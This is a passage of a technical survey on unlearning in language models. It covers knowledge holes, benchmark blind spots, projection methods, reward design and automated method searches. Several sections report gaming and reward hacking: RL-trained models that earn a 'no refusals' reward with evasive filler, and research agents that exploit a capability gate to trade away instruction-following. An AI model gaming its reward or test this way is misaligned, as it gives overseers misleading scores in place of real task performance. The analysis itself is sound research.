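| 1 | 6.15 | 8.1% | 1.14 | 87.1% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 65.2% | 1.06 | 94.9% |
| 3 | 4.66 | 27.6% | 1.09 | 91.7% |

This kept the harm score at zero, but each round revealed more lost abilities. Even on the 600 questions in the retain set that the search had found, the score rose only from 1.11 to 2.25, so training directly on a question didn't reliably protect the model's ability to answer it.

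The model did better on the adjacent questions in the first round. Its score on the 100 in the retain set rose from 3.41 to 6.09. The reported averages imply that its score on the 61 left out rose by about as much, from 3.5 to 6.2, so the protection seems to have carried over to similar questions. But the score fell to 2.45 in the second round, even though the same 100 questions were still in the retain set. These swings could be mostly chance, given how much LLMU's results varied between random seeds in the other experiment.

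Ko and colleagues compare the repeated appearance of new holes to peeling an onion. A retain term can push damage into areas it doesn't cover, but we can't tell from their results whether the total damage grew or shrank, because the search score was near its minimum every time. They call for methods that predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it during unlearning. Su and colleagues later worked on predicting it. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes protecting it by sampling retain examples more often when they are close to the forget set. This could help with adjacent knowledge but seems less suited to failures on distant topics like cooking and folklore.

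### Holes in models that process images

In August 2026, You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the idea to models that take both images and text. Their definition also counts refusals. *SafeEraser*, the source of their forget set, had already described a narrower version of the problem: after unlearning, a model may refuse a question from the forget set even when the accompanying image makes it harmless. (*SafeEraser* (2025) calls this over-forgetting.)

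You and colleagues built a fixed set of 800 prompts by taking phrases and answer structures from harmful answers and applying them to harmless topics. One prompt describes making a bath bomb, with steps such as packing a powder mixture tightly into a mould, and asks the model to continue. They didn't choose prompts by whether an unlearned model failed on them, so the scores reflect performance on this kind of prompt more fairly than scores on the questions Ko and colleagues found by searching for failures.

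The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 6,128 harmful image-and-question pairs as the forget set and an equal number of science questions as the retain set. PO trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and SPAR is the researchers' own method. MMVet and VizWiz are general tests of image understanding, and GPT-4o graded the quality of answers to the 800 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

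| Model | Harmful requests answered | MMVet | VizWiz | Harmless prompts refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 65.0% | 23.8 | 39.6 | 1.3% | 7.17 |
| + Gradient ascent + KL | 60.3% | 24.2 | 42.7 | 0.8% | 2.85 |
| + NPO | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| + PO | 5.4% | 23.4 | 29.1 | 32.5% | 3.96 |
| + RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 31.7 | 2.9% | 1.47 |
| + SPAR | 0.0% | 25.4 | 37.9 | 2.2% | 7.07 |
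| Qwen | 17.0% | 47.3 | 43.9 | 3.5% | 7.19 |
| + Gradient ascent + KL | 24.8% | 53.1 | 42.5 | 3.7% | 7.13 |
| + NPO | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6% | 1.02 |
| + PO | 5.6% | 56.9 | 42.5 | 30.5% | 2.67 |
| + RMU | 0.0% | 44.3 | 42.9 | 6.9% | 1.19 |
| + SPAR | 80.3% | 54.0 | 47.0 | 3.5% | 7.16 |

The results for RMU and PO support the main claim. Models unlearned with either method forgot the target material well and kept most of their general scores, but did very badly on the 800 prompts. LLaVA's VizWiz score did reflect some of the damage, falling by a fifth with RMU and a quarter with PO.

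You et al. go too far in presenting holes as a systematic result of all four existing methods. NPO scored zero on the general tests, so its collapse was obvious. Gradient ascent with a KL term barely reduced harmful answers on LLaVA and increased them on Qwen, where it also left answer quality almost unchanged.

SPAR (Selective Protection with Anchored Regularization) adds two parts to RMU. The first filters out the two strongest directions in a model's activations before applying the forget term, on the assumption that the strongest directions carry general phrasing and weaker ones carry specific content. Forgetting should then act mainly on the content. SPAR takes these directions from a frozen reference model. When You and colleagues took them from the model in training instead, LLaVA still answered 70.8% of harmful requests, perhaps because training could move harmful content into the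 protected directions. The second part trains the model to predict the ordinary words in harmful answers, with the specific words masked and the image left blank.

On LLaVA, this restored answer quality to 7.07 with no harmful answers. On Qwen, it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 17.0% before unlearning to 80.3%. You et al. suggest that Qwen's activations have too few dimensions to separate phrasing from content, and that SPAR protected the wrong patterns. Turning off the filter lowered the share to 18.7%, which supports part of this explanation. But plain RMU lowered it to 0%, so the second part of SPAR may undo the forgetting by itself.

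Even the LLaVA result depends on careful weighting of the forget and retain terms. Halving the forget weight brought harmful answers back to 73.2%, and cutting the retain weight to a third lowered answer quality to 3.24. The test also favours SPAR, because the method trains on the phrasing of forget-set answers and the 800 prompts reuse that phrasing. Researchers could use a search like Ko and colleagues' to look for failures elsewhere in the repaired model, and You and colleagues list automated discovery as future work.

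## Why an optimizer can hold the score while other skills decline

Several models in the last section lost abilities while their MMLU scores hardly changed. There is a general reason why this can happen. Unlearning is a form of optimization, in which a procedure changes a model step by step to improve some number. The argument has three premises:

1. A retention score tests only some of a model's abilities.
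2. Many different changes to the weights leave that score the same.
3. The pressure to forget selects one of these changes, and skills that nobody measures have no influence on the selection.

So some unmeasured skills may fall while the score holds. The same reasoning applies when a program searches over whole unlearning methods.

A benchmark score covers only some abilities, and a rough count suggests that an optimizer can change a model's weights in many ways without changing the score. Keeping the model's probabilities for all four answer letters unchanged on all 14,042 MMLU questions would impose 56,168 conditions. For a very small update, each condition rules out at most one direction of change. Zephyr has about 7 billion weights, so more than 99.999% of the directions stay open. Keeping only the accuracy fixed is easier, because the probabilities can change.

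Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, shifted the weights of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters each) in random directions. Scores on MMLU, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Inside the stable region, which they call a basin, a model's confidence may change, but it still gets the same questions right and wrong.

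A retain term weakens the last premise somewhat, because it also protects unmeasured skills that overlap with the retain data.

The conclusion is only that a decline is possible. The selected change could happen to leave the other skills alone, or even improve them.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a model has three weights, and each skill is a weighted sum of them with coefficients $a$. If an update changes the weights by $\Delta$, the skill changes by $a \cdot \Delta$. The retained skill, which the score measures, has coefficients (1, 0, 0), so it depends only on the first weight. The skill to be forgotten has coefficients (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an unmeasured skill has coefficients (0, 0.6, 0.8).

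The table shows the smallest update that lowers the forgotten skill by 1 under three different requirements.

| Requirement | Update | Length of update | Retained skill | Unmeasured skill | Skill that reads (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget only | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Also hold the retained skill | (0, −1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Hold the unmeasured skill as well | (0, −1.25, 0.9375) | 1.56 | 0 | 0 | +0.94 |

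To preserve the retained skill, the update can't change the first weight. All of the forgetting must then come from the second weight, which has to fall by 1.25 because $0.8 \times (-1.25) = -1$. The third weight affects neither the retained skill nor the one being forgotten, so the smallest update doesn't change it. The retention score is perfect, but the unmeasured skill falls by $0.6 \times 1.25 = 0.75$, compared with 0.48 when nothing was protected. It loses more because protecting the retained skill moved all of the change onto a weight that the unmeasured skill uses.

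Protecting the unmeasured skill as well requires a larger update, which raises the third weight by 0.9375 to compensate. That increase improves a skill that the smaller updates left unchanged, but it would worsen a skill that reads (0, 0, −1) by the same amount. The new holes that Ko and colleagues found after each repair fit this pattern, though their results can't show whether this was the cause. A real model has far more than three weights, so it has much more room to protect several skills at once.

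### When a decline becomes likely

Unmeasured skills don't have to fall in this example. A skill with direction (0, −0.6, 0.8) would have gained 0.75 from the second update, and if unmeasured skills pointed in random directions, gains would be as common as losses. A decline becomes likely if we also assume that unmeasured skills compete with the objective, so that losing them makes forgetting easier.

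The example has this property if the size of the update is limited. With a maximum update length of 1.25, the optimizer can lower the forgotten skill by 1 if it ignores the unmeasured skill, but only by 0.8 if it has to protect that skill. Short training runs and penalties on large changes both limit the update's size in this way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so at the limit, more of one means less of another. If the machine's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise one in the objective, and score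 higher, so the state would not be final.

This account explains well what would make a decline likely, but unlearning only partly meets its conditions. Researchers stop training long before it converges, and a large model may have enough spare capacity to forget one thing without losing another. A more direct reason to expect losses in adjacent knowledge is that its gradients tend to overlap with those of the forget set. There is less reason to expect a loss in any particular distant skill.

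Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by revising the objective as the machine works. In unlearning, this would mean testing for newly lost skills during training and adding examples of them to the retain set. Ko and colleagues came close to this with their repair rounds.

### Projecting updates away from retained knowledge

Some unlearning methods do almost exactly what the second row of the table describes. They find which directions of change would affect the retain data and remove those directions from the update.

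*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces one called UUE. It inserts a small matrix, called an adapter, after part of each of several middle layers. At first the adapter does nothing, and unlearning then adds a change $E$ to it, so an activation $h$ changes by $Eh$. To choose $E$, the method first runs the retain set through the model and records the activation $h_i$ for every token. A direction $w$ counts as free if the retain tokens hardly use it:

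$$\sum_i (w \cdot h_i)^2 < \gamma$$

The method restricts $E$ so that it responds only to free directions. Within this limit, it pushes the activations on forget text away from a version that would make the original answer more likely, and it penalises large changes. If $H_R$ is the table of all the retain activations, the restriction guarantees that

$$\lVert E H_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma}\, \lVert E \rVert$$

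With $\gamma = 0.01$, the setting in the main TOFU test, the total change across all retain tokens at one adapter is at most a tenth of the size of $E$.

The guarantee covers the recorded retain activations and others that lie almost entirely in the same directions. For any other input, the part of its activation in the free directions can change a lot. In the three-dimensional example, the retained skill uses only the first direction, so the second and third are free, and the unmeasured skill lies entirely within them. The guarantee also covers activations at only one layer, and small changes at several layers can add up to a different answer.

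The results on hazardous knowledge vary widely between models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| + UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| + UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |

Zephyr lost 12 points on MMLU, about a third of its margin above guessing, despite the projection. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the retain set was Wikitext, which contains no MMLU questions. The paper reports that UUE beat RMU on Zephyr, but its RMU model scored 42.4% on MMLU and 40.9% on WMDP biology. Li and colleagues reached 57.1% and 31.2% with RMU on the same model, so the comparison probably used poor settings for RMU.

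UUE did better on TOFU, where the retain set included questions about the other invented authors. After Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the authors with UUE, its word-overlap score for those authors fell from 0.97 to 0.48, fairly close to the retrained reference's 0.40. Its score for retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 under NPO, so the model lost some ability even on the kind of input that the projection protects.

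The projection helps. Without it, a smaller model, Phi-1.5, kept much less of its utility, and its forget quality also fell. The paper also tested smaller samples of Wikitext. Phi-1.5's retention scores held up under moderate cuts but declined under larger ones. Its word-overlap score on the forget set hardly changed, so that score did not show that the retain set had become too small.

Other methods project gradients instead of activations. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes one, GU, that keeps each update at right angles to the gradients of the retain loss. This leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, meaning for very small steps. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) works out what remains for a step of size $\eta$ when the method removes only the average retain gradient:

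$$\Delta \ell_r \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

where $g$ is the forget gradient after projection and $H$ describes how the retain loss curves. Steps a tenth as large each leave a hundredth of the error, though training then needs about ten times as many. This version also protects only the average loss, so some retain examples can get worse while others improve.

These methods also don't protect earlier removals. If a developer removes one person's data in March and another's in June, the June update keeps performance on the retain set stable but could bring back some of what the model forgot in March.

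Stricter projection can also block the forgetting. If the forget text uses only directions that the retain text also uses, UUE can't change the forget text's activations. *KUDA* loosens its projection for this reason. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a difficulty threshold beyond which no small update can achieve the required forgetting without harming the retain set. The extreme case is a forget set identical to the retain set.

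Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove that a model can succeed completely on the retain set and still be wrong on nearby inputs. They study a simple classifier that learns random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the entire retain set. In the limit, it agrees with the retrained reference on every retained example. But if a new input is a mixture of retained examples plus half of a forgotten one, the classifier's output is off by half of what the reference would output for the forgotten example. More training on the retain set can't fix this, because the error comes from what the model learned to output on the forget set. Dolgova and Stich instead replaced the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on retained neighbours, which brought an image classifier much closer to the retrained reference.

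### Four rewards for forgetting

Reinforcement learning gives the optimizer more freedom, because the model can earn the reward with any kind of answer. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used it to make Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights forget ten famous people, one at a time. They wanted the model to still give useful answers to questions about the person. For example, if asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style, it should talk about martial arts in general.

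Their training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes eight answers and a reward $r_i$ scores each one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

so only differences within the group matter. All the training questions were about the person to be forgotten, and a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. The researchers compared four rewards:

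- *Forbidden words* gives 1 if the answer contains no term from a list about the person, and 0 otherwise.
- *No refusals* uses the same list, but an answer that passes gets between 0.4 and 1, with more if a separate classifier thinks it is not a refusal.
- *Rubric* has a language model check each answer. A useful answer on the broader topic gets 1, and one that reveals facts about the person gets 0.
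- *Refusal* gives the classifier's probability that the answer is a refusal.

Afterwards, a different language model judged each trained model's answers to 60 new questions about the person. The table shows medians over the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model, which had a short round of training on broad-topic answers before GRPO. The RWKU forget score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Change in forget score | MMLU | Useful on broader topic | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids |
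|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | −0.32 | 67.8% | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| No refusals | −0.22 | 68.7% | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Rubric | −0.22 | 67.5% | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusal | −0.26 | 67.5% | 7% | 0% | 100% |

All four rewards lowered the forget score, and the MMLU scores are within 1.2 points of one another. The forbidden-words model refused or avoided most questions and still revealed facts in a third of its answers, even though it looks best on those two scores. The rubric model's 83% rate of refusal or avoidance is less of a problem than it looks, because that label includes steering away from the person, which the rubric rewards.

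The decline was partly visible in RWKU's other scores. The refusal model had the lowest fluency score, and its score fell the most on questions about neighbours. But the rubric model ranked below the forbidden-words model on the neighbour test, so that test didn't identify the best behaviour either.

Some models earned the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with the no-refusals reward but without the preparatory round, refused or avoided every question in the median case. Asked about Karl Marx and the Industrial Revolution, it wrote paragraphs about its duty to follow the law, which the classifier did not count as a refusal. Its MMLU score was 60.8%, in line with the other models of that size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to refuse benefited from the opposite error. Asked about Marlon Brando's acting, it replied only, "This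 method is transformative," which the classifier counted as a refusal.

The forbidden-words reward is the clearest example of how an optimizer selects among behaviours that score equally. A refusal and a useful answer both earn a reward of 1 if they avoid the listed terms. After the preparatory round, the 1.5-billion-weight model ended up refusing or avoiding 99% of questions, while the 7-billion-weight model did so for 18% but revealed facts in half of its answers. Both models had the same reward, so the difference came from what each tended to write.

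With the rubric, the best reward, the 7-billion-weight model scored 32.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 42.8% after the preparatory round alone. Its MMLU score barely differed, at 75.4% with the rubric and 75.5% without it. Training the model to replace specific facts with general background may have made it do the same with unrelated trivia. The model could well still retain those facts, since the training may have changed only how it answers.

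Balbastre and colleagues ran each combination of person, reward and model once and used a single model judge, so small differences mean little. The audit also asked only about the forgotten people, so it doesn't test distant skills. It is still strong evidence that models with similar scores can behave very differently near the target.

None of the four rewards included questions that the model should answer normally. An earlier method, *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), rewards refusals on questions about the target and ordinary answers to matching questions about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling when the target is Stephen King. The researchers added the matching questions after finding that a model trained only to refuse often refused similar questions too. But part of the reward for a matching question depends only on avoiding a list of refusal phrases, so evasive filler would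 still earn some reward.

### Does shared structure protect unmeasured skills?

One objection to the three-dimensional example is that real skills overlap. A model uses the same grammar and much of the same reasoning for history and chemistry, so protecting one should help protect the other.

There is good evidence of this for broad skills. In the *RA²* experiments, for example, the 25 Wikitext passages preserved MMLU scores. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found something similar in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained models on various new tasks and recorded how much each task made the model forget each of many older examples. A few patterns often explained most of the forgetting, well enough to predict which examples a new task would damage. If unlearning damage is equally regular, a modest set of well-chosen tests could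 reveal most of it, but these experiments did not try to remove anything from the models.

But shared structure also connects unmeasured skills to the forgotten one. In the example, a skill that reads (0.8, 0.6, 0) shares most of its structure with the retained skill. It loses 0.96 when nothing is protected and 0.75 when the retained skill is protected. Protection helps only with the shared part, and the rest of the skill depends on the weight whose change causes the forgetting.

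Experiments on real models also support this objection, including the one in which Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other subjects. *GONE* (2026) found that retained facts changed more after unlearning when their activations were closer to those of the forgotten facts, and that the change was limited when similarity was low. The objection is therefore fairly convincing for general language ability and for subjects far from the target, but weak for adjacent knowledge, which shares structure with both the forgotten and the retained knowledge.

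### Do small updates limit the harm?

The other objection is that unlearning changes the weights only slightly, so it can't do much damage. In the linear example this is correct up to a point. A skill that reads $a$ can change by at most

$$|a \cdot \Delta| \le \lVert a \rVert \, \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

so a smaller update does put a lower ceiling on the harm. But the same ceiling applies to the forgetting. The forgotten skill has a reading of length 1, so lowering it by 1 takes an update of length at least 1. An update that large can also lower any other skill of the same length by 1, if that skill points the same way. The limit therefore rules out losses much larger than the intended one, but not losses of the same size.

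The basins that Chen and colleagues found are the best evidence for the objection. At one noise level, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's result on a safety test unchanged. But an unlearning update isn't random, because it is optimized to destroy something. When they searched for the most harmful direction instead, a change no larger than the random ones quickly ruined every ability they tested.

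Ordinary fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Ten training steps on harmful requests moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction along which its safety behaviour collapsed rapidly, while its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact. This shows that brief training can destroy one ability without changing scores on three common benchmarks, although the experiment was not unlearning and its training data targeted the behaviour that was lost.

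## Automated searches that select methods by score

The optimizers described so far adjust one model's weights during one training run. Choosing between unlearning methods adds a second layer of optimization. A researcher, a program or an AI agent trains models with many methods, gives each model a combined score for forgetting and retention, and keeps the method that scores best. If method $m$ produces a model with weights $\theta_m$, and $s$ is the combined score, the search picks

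$$m^* = \arg\max_m \, s(\theta_m)$$

As in the three-weight example, a skill that doesn't affect $s$ has no influence on this choice.

Selecting methods by score can also undo a precaution taken in training. Li and colleagues kept MMLU out of RMU's retain term so that MMLU could serve as an independent test. If a search compares hundreds of methods by their MMLU scores, it fits the selected method to MMLU even though no training run included an MMLU question. Researchers already do some of this by hand when they tune a method and report its best settings, but an automated search can try far more candidates.

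### A search over loss functions

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, February 2026) automated the design of the unlearning loss. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small language model with 4 billion weights, writes each candidate loss as a short Python function and specifies how long to train with it. The function can use only four quantities: the average log-probabilities of the forget answers and the retain answers, each under the current model and the original one.

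EvoMU trains a model with each candidate and scores the result. It starts with 10 losses, keeps the best 5, and has Qwen write 5 variations of each. From those 25 it keeps the best 3 and requests 10 variations of each, so a run tests 65 losses in all. Before writing a variation, Qwen sees the parent's code, its training history and its benchmark results. The selection score gives forgetting and utility equal weight:

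$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Utility} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Forget}$$

Selection does remove bad candidates. Some of Qwen's early loss functions rewarded the model for making forget-set answers more likely, and none of these reached the final round.

On WMDP, the winning loss lowered the biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 73% to 25%, the level of guessing. It also lowered MMLU from 65% to 53%, which is 30% of the model's margin above guessing. That is a large loss for the best of 65 candidates, although the strongest earlier method, SimNPO, left MMLU at 44% with the same amount of forgetting. (An appendix describes the forget set as the WMDP biology questions themselves. If the models trained on the same questions that later tested them, the forgetting score is weak evidence that they lost the underlying knowledge.)

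The winning loss is also less new than it looks:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[1.5\left(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, which never changes, so both $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms are constants and have no effect on training. The loss therefore reduces to gradient difference with a weight of 1.5 on the forget term. The loss that won on TOFU's 5% task has the same form, with a weight of 1.2. Batorski and Swoboda say the reference terms keep training stable, which subtracting a constant can't do.

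Batorski and Swoboda's own gradient difference baseline reduced MMLU to 26%, so the weight, the length of training and other settings must account for most of the gap between 26% and 53%. To show that EvoMU does more than tune existing methods, they searched widely over SimNPO's settings, and SimNPO still scored below EvoMU on TOFU. A similar search over gradient difference would have been a better comparison.

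### Adding scores and multiplying them

An average of forgetting and utility can favour a ruined model. The table weights the two equally, using the EvoMU paper's WMDP results and taking forgetting as 1 minus biology accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in it. A row for pure guessing is added for comparison.

| Model | Forgetting | MMLU | Plain average | Rescaled product |
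|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.460 | 0 |
| Pure guessing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.495 | 0.02 |
| UNDIAL | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.550 | 0.40 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.595 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.620 | 0.62 |
| EvoMU, loss found on WMDP | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.640 | 0.70 |
| EvoMU, loss found on TOFU | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.645 | 0.77 |

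By the plain average, gradient difference beats the original model, although its MMLU score is one point above guessing. This isn't a quirk of one row. If a model's accuracy is $a$ on WMDP and $u$ on MMLU, its average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a + u) = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u - a)$$

A model that guesses on both tests scores exactly 0.5. An untouched model scores lower than that whenever its accuracy on hazardous biology is higher than its accuracy on MMLU, which was true of Llama-3-8B here and of Zephyr and Yi-34B in the original WMDP experiments. For all three, a search using this score would rank a model reduced to guessing above the untouched model.

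The rescaled product avoids this. It measures each score from the level of guessing and then multiplies the two:

$$\frac{0.73 - a}{0.73 - 0.25} \times \frac{u - 0.25}{0.65 - 0.25}$$

The score is the share of above-chance biology accuracy that the model lost, multiplied by the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that it kept. An unchanged model scores zero, and so does a model reduced to guessing. Gradient difference scores 0.02, which is within rounding error of zero. The shares are multiplied because averaging them would give both the unchanged model and the guessing model 0.5.

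Batorski and Swoboda describe both parts of their score as normalised but don't explain how they normalised them for WMDP, so their search may have ranked these models differently. Either way, EvoMU did not select a ruined model. The plain average is more dangerous when every candidate seriously damages the model, because it then scores an unchanged model no higher than a damaged one.

The product uses the overall MMLU score, so it is as insensitive as that score to the loss of ability in a single subject.

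Equal weighting causes a different problem on TOFU, where the retrained reference defines the right amount of forgetting. The reference's answers about forgotten authors still share 39% of the words of the correct answers, since a sensible guess repeats the author's name and ordinary phrases, while those from EvoMU's winner share none. With word overlap and answer probability as the forgetting terms, the reference would score about 0.68, below NPO at 0.70, gradient difference at 0.78 and EvoMU at 0.82. The score therefore rewards forgetting more than the reference does. An overlap of zero also suggests that the model no longer writes normal answers to these questions.

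A search can also miss damage if the utility half of its score is only a combined figure. When Batorski and Swoboda trained every candidate for a fixed 10 epochs, word overlap on the retained authors fell to 0.66, compared with 0.90 for their usual winner and 0.98 before unlearning. Yet TOFU's combined model utility was 0.63, slightly above the original model's 0.62, because scores on real authors and world facts had risen.

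### Does a transferred loss show that the search didn't overfit?

To address the concern that EvoMU finds losses that suit only one benchmark, Batorski and Swoboda applied the loss it found on TOFU's 5% task, unchanged, to other tasks. On TOFU's 10% task, with a different model, it matched the utility of the loss found for that task (0.58). On WMDP, it produced less forgetting than the loss the search chose for WMDP but kept MMLU at 62%, and it scores better by both calculations in the table.

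It did worse on MUSE, where the model still scored 64.2 on questions about the news articles it was meant to forget. That is about the same as the original model's score in the MUSE experiments, so it had hardly forgotten them. On the books task, its score for retained knowledge was 46.8, against 53.6 for the specialised loss. Batorski and Swoboda attribute the weaker results to the difference between short answers and long texts.

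The success on WMDP is fair evidence that the loss doesn't depend on details of TOFU. It is less surprising because the loss is gradient difference, which researchers already use on all these benchmarks. It is also little evidence about unmeasured skills, because MMLU was the only retention test on WMDP. To find out whether the winning models lost other abilities, someone would have to test them on abilities that no part of the search had scored.

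### A competition score and the agents that pursued it

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, used a product. Entrants received a model that predicts a person's age from a photograph and had to remove the influence of some of the people in its training data. There were 1,121 teams, so this was selection by score on a large scale, with people doing the searching. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the formula:

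$$\text{score} = F \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_u)}{\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_r)} \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}(\theta_u)}{\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}(\theta_r)}$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ is the retrained reference and $F$ is forgetting quality. To compute $F$, the organisers produced many unlearned and many retrained models. For each forgotten photograph, they compared how confident the two groups were in the right age and looked for the cut-off that best told them apart. If the best cut-off misclassifies half of each group, the groups are indistinguishable on that photograph. If it misclassifies only a tenth, the unlearned models still differ clearly from the reference.

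This score doesn't reward forgetting beyond the reference, because that would also make the groups easy to tell apart. It also drops sharply if accuracy collapses, since a model with half the reference's accuracy on both the retain and test sets keeps only a quarter of its forgetting quality. But a higher $F$ can offset smaller losses. With 95% of the reference's accuracy on the retain set and 90% on the test set, the multiplier is 0.855, so a 17% gain in $F$ restores the score. Both accuracies are also averages over all the photographs, so losing accuracy on a small group of people who resemble the forgotten ones would lower the score only slightly.

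*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition into a task for AI agents. An agent can edit the unlearning method but not the evaluation code, and it develops the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of objects and animals. The researchers then take the version with the best development score and run it on the face data, which the agent has not seen. A result of 0 matches a simple baseline, and 100 matches the best human entry.

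Seven combinations of model and setup scored between −94.7 and 11.8, even though each score is the best of eight attempts. The lowest came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote a method that ran gradient ascent on the forget set and then trained normally on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that separating these phases prevented the method from balancing forgetting against retention. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

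A more recent benchmark suggests that agents have become much better at raising a forgetting score, although the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 18 research tasks, including an unlearning task based on TOFU. All six used GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps per run. On the unlearning task, they improved on the baseline by 0.79 to 0.97 of the range between the worst and best possible scores. Every agent's average improvement across all 18 tasks was below 0.2. The unlearning figures cover only forget quality, the task's main measure, so they don't show how much other ability the winning models kept.

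### A pass or fail rule for capability

A *capability gate* rejects any method whose retention scores fall too far, while the search maximises something other than retention. Although it was not about unlearning, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used this kind of search to target ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

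For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator used three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it computed the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting level scored zero.

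The evaluator tested capability separately from this mean, using 300 MMLU questions, 200 problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about things like format. It computed a 95% confidence interval for each score and disqualified a method if any of the three intervals lay entirely below the original model's.

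The gate rejected methods, including some proposed by human researchers. The best methods the agents found reduced all ten failures on benchmarks the agents had never seen. MMLU scores held or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores held or rose for seven, with a largest drop of 10 points.

IFEval scores fell for all ten methods. They fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination), yet every method passed the gate. MMLU scores alone would not have shown this. If training had no real effect on instruction-following and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. The results aren't fully independent, since they share 200 prompts and some share a starting model, but a real loss is by far the most likely explanation. The gate can't detect this pattern because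 it tests each method separately.

A gate also gives a search reason to sacrifice capability, down to the limit, whenever that improves safety, because losses don't affect a method's score until it fails the gate. A weighted score would fall with every lost point. The agents seem to have responded to this incentive. One of them, working on sycophancy, added a note to the shared literature survey recommending a certain kind of training data as an easy way to regain "capability margin".

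The gate's tests also influenced training. The best method for deception included examples with format instructions modelled on IFEval's, so that the model would keep following such instructions. The model's IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points. If the examples had prevented the drop, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had kept its general ability to follow instructions or only the part that IFEval checks.

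### Why a ten-point drop passes

The leniency follows from the number of questions. If a model scores $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% confidence interval extends to either side by about

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The trained model's interval lies entirely below the original's only if the drop is larger than the sum of the two half-widths, roughly $2h$. The table shows this threshold in points.

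| Accuracy | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 70% | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 80% | 11.1 | 9.1 |

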